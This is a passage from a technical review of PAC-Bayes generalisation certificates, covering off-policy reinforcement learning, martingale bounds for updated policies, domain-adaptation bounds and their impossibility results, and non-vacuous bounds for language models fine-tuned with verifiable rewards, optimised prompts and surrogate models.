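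The mixing-time version for unweighted returns requires a value for τ. PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly rewards along a rollout become uncorrelated. As a precaution, it also checks features of the state and keeps the largest estimate so far. Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating τ makes the certificate overconfident. The theorem assumes τ is known, so its confidence level doesn't account for the risk of underestimating it.

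A slightly adapted example from the same paper shows how the estimate can fail. (The paper uses the original to show that Bellman errors need not form a Markov chain.) A system starts in state A or B. From A it moves to C and stays there, earning 1 at every step. From B it moves to D and stays there, losing 1 at every step. The starting state therefore determines every later reward. But if only 1% of rollouts start in B, a sample of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of including none of them, and its rewards then show no sign of this dependence.

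In experiments on HalfCheetah with fixed values from 1 to 1,000, larger values gave more cautious certificates, which Zitouni and colleagues still considered meaningful. This supports choosing a high value when in doubt. The lowest value tested, 1, is below the minimum of 4 that follows from the definition.

Finally, the proof assumes that the dynamics stay the same between logging and deployment. Importance weighting corrects for the new policy's different actions, but not for a more slippery floor or a weaker motor. Those changes alter the transition probabilities that cancelled in the importance weight. To cover them, an operator would also need a bounded-shift assumption.

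### Certificates for policies that keep changing

Companies often update a policy, deploy it, and use the new records for the next update. The combined log is then not an i.i.d. sample, because earlier results influence later actions. Martingale theory can handle this dependence. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Seldin and colleagues proved PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales in 2011 and 2012.

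Importance-weighted rewards yield a martingale if the contexts are i.i.d. and the weight for each log entry uses the probabilities of the policy in force at the time. Given the past, the expected weighted reward then equals the new policy's expected reward, so the running total of the differences from that value is a martingale. Zitouni and colleagues' objection that reinforcement-learning problems don't naturally yield martingales therefore doesn't apply here.

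*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) uses this to extend the smoothed bound to repeated updates. The factors (1 + λwr)/(1 + λV) now have expected value 1 given the past, so their running product is a martingale that starts at 1. The ordinary proof applies Markov's inequality once, at a fixed sample size. The new proof uses Ville's inequality, under which a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

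The formula is the same as before, with n as the total number of cases so far, but it holds after every update simultaneously. Such bounds are called anytime-valid. An operator can check the certificate after each batch and stop whenever it looks good enough, without reducing the confidence level. The main drawback is that λ must stay the same throughout, so the bound is tightest for only one planned amount of data. Haddouche and Sakhi draw on general methods for such bounds developed earlier by Haddouche and Guedj, and by Chugg, Wang and Ramdas.

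Updating the policy often also improves the data. Haddouche and Sakhi started with a random policy on the CIFAR100 image dataset, which has 100 labels, and kept the total number of interactions fixed. Random guessing gave an average reward of 0.206, and the best possible average was 0.8. Their best method reached 0.207 with a single update and 0.558 with 100 updates. Each improved policy took good actions more often, so the next log contained more information about them.

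This theorem still requires contexts to come from one unchanging distribution. Haddouche and Sakhi prove another version in which the distribution of contexts can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. For K + 1 rounds of m cases each, the average risk over the rounds is at most the average estimated risk plus

(sum over rounds of KL(Q_k‖Q_(k−1)) + ln(1/δ)) / (λ(K + 1)m)

where Q_k is the posterior in round k. The previous round's posterior serves as the prior for the next one. If the policy keeps changing by a similar amount in each round, this penalty doesn't shrink to zero, because the sum grows as fast as the number of rounds.

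The theorem bounds the average risk over past rounds, with each policy judged on the distribution of its own round, but it doesn't bound the risk in the next round. Suppose the warehouse robot fails in 5% of episodes each week for fifty weeks, and then a leak raises its failure rate to 50% in week 51. The average failure rate over all 51 weeks is still only 5.9%.

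## Classifiers moved to a new domain with unlabelled data

A company that certifies a new policy from its own logs can calculate how D′ differs from D, because it knows both policies. When a company moves a classifier to a new domain, it often has only a sample from that domain. Suppose it has trained a classifier to tell favourable book reviews from unfavourable ones, and now wants to use it on kitchen appliance reviews. It has plenty of these reviews, but no labels for them. This is the simplest setting for asking what a company can certify using unlabelled deployment data, because the classifier's decisions don't affect which review comes next.

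Researchers call this problem unsupervised domain adaptation. A case is a text with its correct label, D is the distribution of book reviews, and D′ is that of kitchen reviews. The company has texts and labels from D, but only texts from D′. The policy is a classifier, and a wrong label counts as a failure.

### What disagreement reveals

Suppose we draw two classifiers independently from the posterior Q and give both the same review. There are only two labels, so if the classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Averaging over pairs of classifiers and over reviews gives

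R(Q) = d/2 + e

where d is the disagreement, the probability that the two classifiers give different labels, and e is the joint error, the probability that both are wrong. Likewise, R′(Q) = d′/2 + e′ for the kitchen reviews.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so the company can estimate d′ from the kitchen texts. If pairs of classifiers disagree on 20% of them, the failure rate is at least 10%. But the company can't rule out a failure rate of 80%, because the correct label could go against the majority of the classifiers on every text. Low disagreement doesn't show that the failure rate is low, because classifiers that all make the same mistakes never disagree.

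### The additive bound

Pascal Germain, Amaury Habrard, François Laviolette and Emilie Morvant published a PAC-Bayes bound for this setting in 2013. The bound is the sum of three terms: the risk on D, the difference |d′ − d| between the two disagreements, and a term λ. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) explains that λ depends on the best possible posterior for D′. It includes that posterior's risk and how often its classifiers disagree with those drawn from Q. Finding that posterior requires target labels.

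The original λ could be large even when D′ equalled D. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) removed this defect and halved the disagreement term. The improved bound, which Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) also present in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, is

R′(Q) ≤ R(Q) + |d′ − d|/2 + |e′ − e|

The proof subtracts the formula for R(Q) from the formula for R′(Q) and takes absolute values.

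Suppose the failure rate on book reviews is 10% and pairs of classifiers disagree on 12% of them. The joint error e is then 4%. If disagreement rises to 20% on kitchen reviews, the first two terms of the bound add up to 14%. If the joint error stays at 4%, the bound and the true failure rate are both 14%, but if it rises to 30%, both are 40%. The company can't tell which case it is in.

Earlier bounds by Shai Ben-David and others also included a term that required target labels. Those bounds measured the shift by the largest change in disagreement over all pairs of classifiers the learner might choose. The PAC-Bayes version averages over pairs drawn from Q instead. The average is never larger than the maximum and is much easier to compute, because it doesn't require a search for the worst pair.

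### The multiplicative bound

The second bound of Germain and colleagues, which they first presented in 2015, keeps the target disagreement and bounds only the joint error. In its simplest form,

R′(Q) ≤ d′/2 + βe + η

Here β is the largest density ratio between D′ and D over labelled reviews, so reweighting from D to D′ can multiply the joint error by at most β on labelled reviews that are possible under D. The last term, η, covers those that are impossible under D. It is their share of D′ multiplied by the worst failure rate any available classifier could have on them, so it is never larger than that share.

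With the same figures as before, β = 3 and an uncovered share of 2%, the limit is 10% + 12% + 2% = 24%. Multiplying the whole failure rate by β, as in the simple density-ratio rule, would give 32%. The multiplicative bound is lower because it applies β only to joint errors. It is exact when D′ equals D, because β is then 1 and η is 0.

A more general version replaces the largest ratio with an average of the ratio's q-th power. This can help if very large ratios are rare, but it also replaces the joint error e with e^(1−1/q), which is larger.

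The table shows which terms the company could estimate.

| Term | Bound | Estimable without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Source risk, R(Q) | Additive | Yes, from labelled book reviews |
| Change in disagreement, \|d′ − d\| | Additive | Yes, from texts in both domains |
| Change in joint error, \|e′ − e\| | Additive | No |
| Target disagreement, d′ | Multiplicative | Yes, from kitchen texts |
| Source joint error, e | Multiplicative | Yes, from labelled book reviews |
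| Density ratio, β | Multiplicative | Only if labelling is unchanged, and then with difficulty |
| Uncovered region, η | Multiplicative | Only if labelling is unchanged, and then with difficulty |

The last two rows depend on labelling because β and η compare reviews together with their labels. If a phrase is always praise in book reviews and always a complaint in kitchen reviews, the phrase with its new label is impossible under D and contributes to η, even though the text is familiar.

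Germain and colleagues estimate disagreement and joint error from finite samples by applying the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs of classifiers. Drawing two classifiers independently doubles the KL term to 2KL(Q‖P). In the multiplicative bound, β also multiplies the part of the penalty that comes from the labelled sample.

### The Amazon review experiments

Each bound led to a learning algorithm for linear classifiers. PBDA, based on the additive bound, balances source risk, the difference in disagreement and the KL term. The later DALC balances target disagreement, source joint error and the KL term. Reducing target disagreement pushes the decision boundary away from the target texts and into gaps between groups of them. DALC does this even when it causes some errors on the source reviews. Moving the boundary helps if favourable and unfavourable reviews form separate groups.

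Germain and colleagues tested both on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Training on one product type and testing on another gives twelve tasks. Each task used 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, described by about 40,000 features. They also tested a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, trained only on the source reviews. The table gives error rates on separate target reviews for some of the tasks.

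| Training → deployment | SVM, no adaptation | PBDA | DALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books → kitchen | 25.1% | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| Books → electronics | 29.0% | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Electronics → DVDs | 26.7% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Electronics → kitchen | 12.9% | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Kitchen → electronics | 14.9% | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 23.1% | 20.8% | 20.0% |

DALC had a lower error rate than the SVM on all twelve tasks, and PBDA did on ten. DALC's advantage over PBDA is less certain, since Germain and colleagues report an 89.5% probability that DALC is better, below the usual 95% standard. DASVM, an older adaptive method that doesn't use PAC-Bayes, had an average error rate of 20.4%, between those of DALC and PBDA.

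These experiments used the bounds as training objectives and reported error rates measured with target labels, but no guaranteed limits on error. PBDA leaves out λ, which its designers assume is small. DALC leaves out η and treats β as part of a setting to tune. The researchers chose that setting from a grid by reverse validation, which tests how well a classifier trained on the guessed target labels recovers the known source labels. A certificate for the deployed linear classifier would also have been weaker than one for Q, because that classifier is equivalent to a majority vote over Q. The vote can fail up to twice as often as a classifier drawn at random from Q, so a limit of 24% would become 48%.

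### Two worlds that the data cannot distinguish

A better theorem could not simply remove the terms that require target labels. Suppose, for example, that every review is a single word. Book reviews are either "gripping" (favourable) or "dull" (unfavourable), while half the kitchen reviews are "heavy" and half are "light". If customers want solid cast-iron pans, "heavy" is favourable and "light" is unfavourable. If they want pans they can lift easily, the labels are reversed.

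The company would see the same labelled book reviews and the same unlabelled kitchen reviews in both worlds. Any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add to 100%, because each answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. A limit on the error rate computed from the data would be the same in both worlds, so it can be valid in both only if it is at least 50%. Collecting more reviews of the same kinds would not change this.

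Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) use this type of argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They consider three assumptions:

- The texts in the two domains are similar, as measured by the largest change in disagreement between any two available classifiers.
- Some available classifier has a low error rate in both domains.
- The same text has the same probability of each label in both domains. This is called covariate shift, because only the distribution of the texts changes.

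The first two assumptions together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. For either of those combinations, and for any learning method and any sample sizes, there are cases in which, with probability at least one half, the learned classifier is wrong on at least half of D′.

Covariate shift holds in both kitchen worlds. Since "heavy" and "light" never occur in book reviews, a single labelling rule can cover all four words in either world. Similarity between the domains doesn't solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, the source cases are at odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and the target cases are at even multiples. Classifiers that split the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two domains. But all the source cases have one label and all the target cases have the other, so such a classifier that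 is perfect on the source is wrong on almost every target case.

Reweighting the source data can also make a classifier worse on the target domain. Suppose each review has a score between 0 and 1, and a classifier has to call every review below some threshold favourable and every other review unfavourable. Scores under D are uniform, and reviews are favourable unless they score between 0.7 and 0.9. The best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of reviews. Now suppose all the scores under D′ are above 0.9. If the labelling is unchanged, this classifier is wrong on every target review, and reweighting the training data towards high scores corrects every error. If the high-scoring reviews in D′ are unfavourable instead, the unlabelled data are identical, but the original classifier is right on every target review and the reweighted one is wrong on all of them.

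### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A guarantee is possible if the labelling rule is the same in both domains and the source covers the target, with a bounded ratio of target density to source density. Every kind of target text then appears in D often enough to learn its label, and weighting the source losses by this ratio (importance weighting) gives an unbiased estimate of R′(Q).

Coverage alone is too weak. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their examples still work if the missing cases have a tiny probability in the source. If "heavy" and "light" each made up one in a million book reviews, the density ratio would be 500,000, and a sample of 2,000 book reviews would have a 99.6% chance of containing neither word. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed can grow without limit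 as the number of possible inputs grows, but in some settings most of these samples can be unlabelled target cases, which are often easy to collect.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) assumes a learner knows what unlimited data would reveal, namely the source and target distributions of inputs and the correct labels wherever the source has any cases. It represents the remaining uncertainty by a probability distribution over possible tasks, and evaluates a learner by its overall risk under that distribution. If the company gives the cast-iron world a probability of 90%, calling "heavy" favourable and "light" unfavourable has an expected error rate of 10%, because the error rate is 0% in that world and 100% in the other. This can be a sensible way to choose a classifier, but the 10% comes from the company's beliefs about its customers.

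The company could also label some kitchen reviews. If the classifier makes 40 mistakes on 200 randomly chosen reviews, the held-out bound limits its failure rate to about 27.5% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes only that future kitchen reviews come from the same distribution as the 200, and nothing about book reviews. As in the obstacle experiment, a few hundred cases from the new domain are likely to be more useful than a bound that relies on the old domain.

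### Computing the bounds for neural networks

In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) asked whether such bounds could work as certificates when the assumptions do hold. They list 25 earlier bounds and mark none as fully computed in the paper that proposed it. One reason, given in *ODD* (2025), a paper on estimating target performance from unlabelled data, is that the divergence between domains is generally hard to estimate.

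They built two image tasks in which labelling was unchanged and the source covered the target. One mixed plain and coloured handwritten digits in different proportions. The other trained on chest X-rays mostly from one collection and tested on X-rays from another. The largest density ratio was about 11 in both. They computed the additive and multiplicative bounds, a bound based on a general distance between the sets of images, and an importance-weighted bound:

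R′(Q) ≤ r_w(Q)/γ + β(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n)

where r_w(Q) is the weighted training failure rate and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 11, each labelled image counts for only an eleventh of a case in the penalty.

All four bounds were vacuous with ordinary priors. Learning the prior from part of the source data, as in the robot work, made non-vacuous bounds possible on both tasks. The additive bound was the tightest, but Breitholtz and Johansson needed target labels to compute it. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest that needed no target labels. The multiplicative bound was usually looser because it multiplies every joint error by the largest ratio, while importance weighting gives each image its own ratio.

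This is the best evidence that unlabelled data can support a useful certificate, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew how they had mixed the images and treated the importance weights as exact. Real images and texts have many features, so the two domains may hardly overlap, as with the thirty obstacle radii. The bounds were also poor guides to when to stop training, since they weren't lowest when the target error was lowest.

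### Recent bounds and learned density ratios

A company that doesn't know the density ratio has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate affect the certificate. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) separates the bias this causes from sampling error. For losses between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the average absolute error of the estimated ratio under D. If the ratio is off by 0.05 on average, the bias can put the estimated failure rate off by up to five percentage points. A larger labelled sample won't reduce this bias unless the ratio estimate also improves.

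Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratio. They require the weights to average 1 under D, and they can also require the weighted averages of chosen features to match those in the target sample. Above a minimum sample size, their certificate is anytime-valid, like the one for logged data. They tested the method on artificial data with a known ratio and on real tabular data. One certificate for a fixed sample size failed to reach its stated coverage, and the coverage on different splits of the data closely tracked how much the labels had shifted. They attribute the failure to the violated assumption. That seems right, but a company without target labels could not have detected the violation.

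Other recent work tries to describe changes in labelling more precisely. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) credits a 2019 analysis with showing that the joint-error term in the older bounds hides such changes. That analysis replaced the term with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. But *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that this difference is undefined where the domains don't overlap. In the one-word example, it would depend on a book reviewers' label for "heavy" that doesn't exist.

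The additive bound is also still used as a training objective. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it to adjust forecasting models after deployment, and acknowledges that the labelling term can't be estimated without target labels. Minimising the other terms may well improve the forecasts, as it did for the Amazon reviews, but their sum is not an upper limit on the error.

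## Language models trained by reinforcement learning and certified on new prompts

The company with the kitchen reviews had many new cases but no labels for them. Graded cases are easier to get for mathematics problems and programming tasks, because a program can often check the answers. Companies use such tasks to train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model typically earns 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 otherwise. Each task, written as a prompt, is one case, and the language model is the policy. The main difficulty is the KL term, because training can move a model with billions of weights very far from any prior.

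### Certificates for networks with more weights than data

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the MNIST certificates mentioned earlier by training networks to minimize the bound. The networks separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to spread a Gaussian posterior as widely as the training error allowed. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights.

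For a network with 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144 nats and the bound on the error rate was 16.1%. The actual error rate was about 3.4%. With random labels, the KL term rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound became vacuous, as it should, because a network that has memorised random labels can only guess on new images.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and counted each document as one case. Their upper bound on its error rate was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. This required restricting training so severely that the model often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 predicted much better, but its bound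 was vacuous.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used martingales to count each token as a data point. Their sample of 1.2 trillion tokens was large enough for a non-vacuous bound on LLaMA2-70B, with its 70 billion weights stored at as few as two bits each. But the bound covers only new continuations of contexts already in the training text, and an agent meets new contexts all the time.

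### Description length in place of the KL term

These language-model bounds apply to a single trained model h rather than a distribution over models, so the KL term is ln(1/P(h)), as for the point masses described earlier. A suitable discrete prior P exists once the weights are quantised, meaning rounded to a small set of allowed values.

The prior is built from a code, fixed in advance, that turns each quantised model into a string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, the prior can give a model with a C-bit string probability 2^(−C), and these probabilities add up to at most one. The KL term is then C ln 2, so each bit adds about 0.69 nats. In practice, using a code that also marks where the string ends adds at most 2 ln C more.

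The proof uses a weighted union bound. It assigns each model h a share δP(h) of the permitted failure probability δ, and Hoeffding's inequality converts that share into a penalty for the model. Models with shorter descriptions get larger shares and therefore smaller penalties.

The code may use anything fixed before the sample is drawn, such as the network's architecture, the seed of a random number generator or the weights of an existing base model. Someone who already has the base model needs only the change from it to reconstruct the fine-tuned model, so only the change counts towards C. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on QQP, a two-way classification dataset. They obtained an error limit of 35.3% when they started from pretrained weights, compared with 71.7%, which is worse than guessing, when they started from random weights.

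The saving is essential for a modern model. Four billion weights at 16 bits each take up 64 billion bits. With a sample of 456,285 tasks, the square-root penalty for the whole model would be about 220, and a penalty of 1 already makes the bound vacuous.

### Random answers as fixed noise

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this approach to models trained with RLVR. A language model draws each token at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Training also changes the probabilities of its possible answers.

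The paper uses the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. For every token in the vocabulary, the method draws a random number, called noise, from a fixed Gumbel distribution and adds it to the model's score for that token. The token with the highest total comes next in the answer. Each token is therefore selected with exactly the probability the model gives it. The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the model's weights, and for a given model, the prompt and the noise determine the answer.

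Suppose there are n prompts and k answers to each, with rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every fine-tuned model h at once,

V(h) ≥ V̂(h) − (1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

where V(h) is the expected reward under D and V̂(h) is the average over the recorded answers. The 1 in the first bracket accounts for the draw of prompts and the 1/√k for the draw of answers.

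Grading 64 answers to each of several hundred thousand prompts would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues graded answers to 4,096 randomly chosen prompts. Sampling the prompts adds √(ln(3/δ)/(2 × 4,096)) to the bound, or 2.2 percentage points at δ = 0.05, and changes ln(2/δ) in the formula to ln(3/δ).

The 1/√k term is unnecessary if the researchers generate the answers after fixing the model. Each sampled prompt with its 64 answers then contributes one independent number between 0 and 1, so the 2.2 points already cover the randomness of the answers. Leaving out the term would tighten the mathematics certificate below by about one point.

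### A large search and a small adapter

The bound depends on the length of the description of the final change to the model, but not on the search that found that change. Zhu and colleagues therefore train two models. The first, called the teacher, learns by RLVR with an ordinary adapter, which is a set of extra weights added to the frozen base model. The adapter has enough capacity for the teacher to explore, but its description is far too long for a useful certificate.

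The second model, the student, uses a much smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It places 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 points in the network and expands them into full weight changes using fixed matrices. These matrices come from the base model's weights and a random seed, so they add nothing to C. The student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation. This gives it much more feedback than a single reward at the end of each answer.

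Finally, the researchers round each of the student's 3,984 numbers to one of five levels and compress the result with a code that uses fewer bits for common levels. In the programming student, over 80% of the numbers round to a single level near zero, so the whole description takes only 3,426 bits.

The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the tiny adapter by RLVR without a teacher lowered the certified accuracy by 15 points on average. An ordinary adapter on the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

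### Certificates on four kinds of task

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights. In all four domains, the certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the certified student's measured accuracy. The last column of the table comes from the formula above, using the allowance for 4,096 sampled prompts at 95% confidence.

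| Domain | Tasks | Description length in bits | Measured minus certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The mathematics adapter's complexity term is about 5,360 nats, close to the MNIST network's 5,144, but its sample is eight times as large. Zhu and colleagues use the square-root form of the bound. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that grade other models' outputs, uses a form equivalent to the kl bound.

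The largest gain was on SQL, where the base model was right only about 4% of the time. Some of that gain may have come from learning to follow format instructions, since the check required the final query in a particular form. This doesn't affect the certificate's validity, but the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how much the model learned about databases.

The SQL figures also depend on what counts as an independent case. The 2.5 million questions are synthetic and cover 16,583 databases, about 150 questions per database. Lotfi and colleagues note that, for text, one can always draw independently from a fixed collection, however similar its members are. D is then that collection, but a company that connects the agent to its own database cares more about performance on new databases. If we count each database as one case, the penalty for the adapter rises from 3 points to about 41.

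### Agents that take several turns

The SQL student is a simple agent. It can send trial queries to the database and read the results for up to five turns before it must give its final answer.

The theorem covers this five-turn exchange because the database always returns the same result for the same query, so the task and the noise for all five turns determine the whole exchange. The exchange counts as one case with one reward, as a whole robot run did for Majumdar and colleagues, so extra turns don't increase the penalty.

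The proof still works for a random environment if its randomness can be written as noise with a fixed distribution. A simulated customer who replies at random from a fixed list would satisfy this condition. Zhu and colleagues exclude live tools and environments that change between training and deployment. If a search engine updates its index or a database administrator renames a column, the same query can return a different result, which changes the reward for a given prompt and noise even if users keep asking the same questions.

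### Prompts from a different distribution

The certificates assume that D′ equals D, which Zhu and colleagues name as a limitation. An operator could instead make the bounded-shift assumption described earlier, but that would weaken the guarantee considerably here too. Allowing for a shift of 0.08 nats would lower a certified accuracy of 56% to about 36%.

The paper also has a theorem for prompts from another distribution. It requires n′ prompts drawn from D′, a way to grade the answers, and a model chosen without using those prompts. With k′ answers per prompt, the expected reward under D′ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least the average reward on those prompts minus

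(1 + 1/√k′) √(ln(2/δ) / 2n′)

For 1,000 prompts with 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 4.8 points. The result is a held-out bound under D′, so it has no term for description length, although Zhu and colleagues call it a PAC-Bayes bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the 1,000 prompt averages gives a penalty of 3.9 points, even with one answer per prompt.

In an appendix, the researchers tested each student on the three domains it had not been trained on. All twelve certificates were non-vacuous, and nine exceeded the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student transferred best, with a certified accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The SQL student did worst, and its certified accuracy on mathematics was 4.0 points below the base model's. The penalty, which is 2.4 points for 4,096 prompts with 64 answers each, could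 account for more than half of that shortfall. No student trained on another domain had a certified accuracy above 13% on SQL.

These results show that training on one domain can help in another, but the original certificates gave no way to predict which transfers would succeed. The researchers had to grade answers in the new domain to find out.

### What PAC-Bayes adds to a fresh test

Fresh graded prompts would also have given better certificates in the original domains. Each training run used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64 prompts). The researchers tried three learning rates each for the teacher and the student. Even if all six runs used different prompts, they used at most 76,800, leaving more than 360,000 tasks unused in each domain.

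A held-out bound computed on 4,096 of the unused tasks would have a penalty of about 1.9 points, compared with 6.0 to 10.9 for the published certificates. It would also apply to the teacher, which is more accurate and needs no compression.

As in the fifty-policy example, PAC-Bayes needs no separate test tasks and stays valid however often the trainer adjusts the adapter. But it needs far more tasks than a held-out test does. For an adapter of 7,726 bits, a penalty of 10 points requires about 270,000 tasks with PAC-Bayes and about 150 with a held-out bound.

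The description length also helps explain why the student generalises. The mathematics adapter has less than 0.02 bits per task, so it can store the answers to only a small fraction of them. Most of the improvement must come from something that many tasks have in common. A held-out test would show that the student succeeds on new tasks, but not how small a change was enough.

### Tasks that the base model may have seen

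An adapter of a few thousand bits can't memorise half a million answers, but the base model has 64 billion bits, which the bound doesn't count. Leaving them out is valid only if the base model doesn't depend on the sampled tasks. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a distribution centred on the pretrained model as the natural prior for this kind of training, but also requires the prior to be fixed independently of the sample. If the pretraining data contained the sampled tasks, a prior centred on the pretrained model doesn't meet that requirement.

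Zhu and colleagues list their task collections but don't discuss whether Qwen3.5-4B had seen them in pretraining. The collections had all appeared by the end of 2025, and the Qwen team released the model in February 2026, so overlap is possible. It seems likely for older collections of exam questions in the general-knowledge domain, such as ARC and MMLU.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the base model had memorised the answers to all 456,285 mathematics tasks and could solve no others. An adapter that changed nothing would need almost no bits, and the model's accuracy on the sample would be 100%. The formula would then certify an accuracy of about 97%, when the true accuracy on new tasks was zero. The theorem fails because its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, treating the model as fixed while the sample is drawn, but here the base model was built from the sample.

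Partial overlap also inflates measured accuracy. If the base model had memorised 10% of the tasks and the student solved half of the rest, the measured accuracy would be 55%, but the accuracy on new tasks would be 50%. This five-point error is nearly as large as the whole penalty in the SQL certificate, and the 95% confidence level doesn't account for it.

Pretraining causes a problem only if it included the particular tasks in the sample. Pretraining on other tasks from the same distribution would make a better prior, like the robot priors learned from a separate part of the data. A low score for the base model doesn't rule out pretraining on the sampled tasks, because the model may have stored answers that it gives only after learning the right format.

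Held-out tests have the same problem if the base model has seen the test tasks. This also applies to the cross-domain experiment, which used the same four collections. The most reliable remedy is to use tasks written after the base model's training data were collected. Removing known duplicates would help, but reworded copies are harder to find.

### Certificates for optimised prompts

Few companies have 270,000 graded tasks. With 1,000 tasks, a penalty of 10 points limits the description to only about 16 bits. One way to make such a small change is to keep the weights fixed and choose the instructions that precede each case. The policy is then the fixed language model with a particular prompt. A language model also provides the prior, where P(h) is the probability that it writes the prompt, so short, natural instructions incur a smaller penalty than long or strange ones.

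Akinwande and colleagues used this method in 2023 to get tight bounds for image classification with thousands of examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang tried it with about 160 examples in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025). They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech, and searched for the prompt with the lowest bound. To improve the prior, they first told the model that the prompt would be for detecting hate speech.

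The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound. The informed prior gave it a probability of about 1 in 37 million, which is a complexity of 17.4 nats. The published upper bound on its error rate was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its error rate on test comments was 11.2%. A longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had a complexity of 83.3 nats and a vacuous bound.

The 46.8% figure is hard to reproduce. With the published numbers, the formula that Madras and colleagues say they used gives about 61%, and the kl form gives about 37%. A held-out test on 160 fresh comments would give about 19.5% if the error rate were the same as in training, 13.1%.

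The search also used more comments to test promising prompts, so the sample size depended on earlier results. The ordinary theorem assumes a sample size fixed in advance, though an anytime-valid bound could allow for this dependence. The hate-speech collection had been public since 2020, so Gemini may have seen the comments during training.

### Certificates through a simpler model

Compression produces a certificate for the student, but a company may prefer to deploy the more accurate teacher. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) certifies a model of any size through a simpler surrogate. When the model is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. The model's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires fresh cases from D but no labels.

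The experiments used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and three kinds of surrogate. The bounds in the table hold with 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | Limit for the MNIST network | Limit for the CIFAR10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed adapter | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes posterior | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured error rate of the large network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

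The best results came from the first surrogate, whose certificate is a held-out bound. The CIFAR10 experiment set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. With labels for those images, a direct held-out bound on the large network would be about 6.4%. The method is therefore useful mainly when labels are much harder to get than cases. This is rarely true when a program grades the answers.

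Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They used a graded loss with a maximum of 0.18 and nearly three million unlabelled reviews. DistilBERT had a measured loss of 0.012 and a certified limit of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower measured loss of 0.010 but a higher certified limit of 0.152, because a small surrogate could not approximate it as closely. Extending the work to generated text remains future work.

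Unlabelled cases from a new distribution D′ would show how often the two models disagree there, but the surrogate's certificate would still apply only to D.

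## Reward models and safety judges whose inputs come from a changing model

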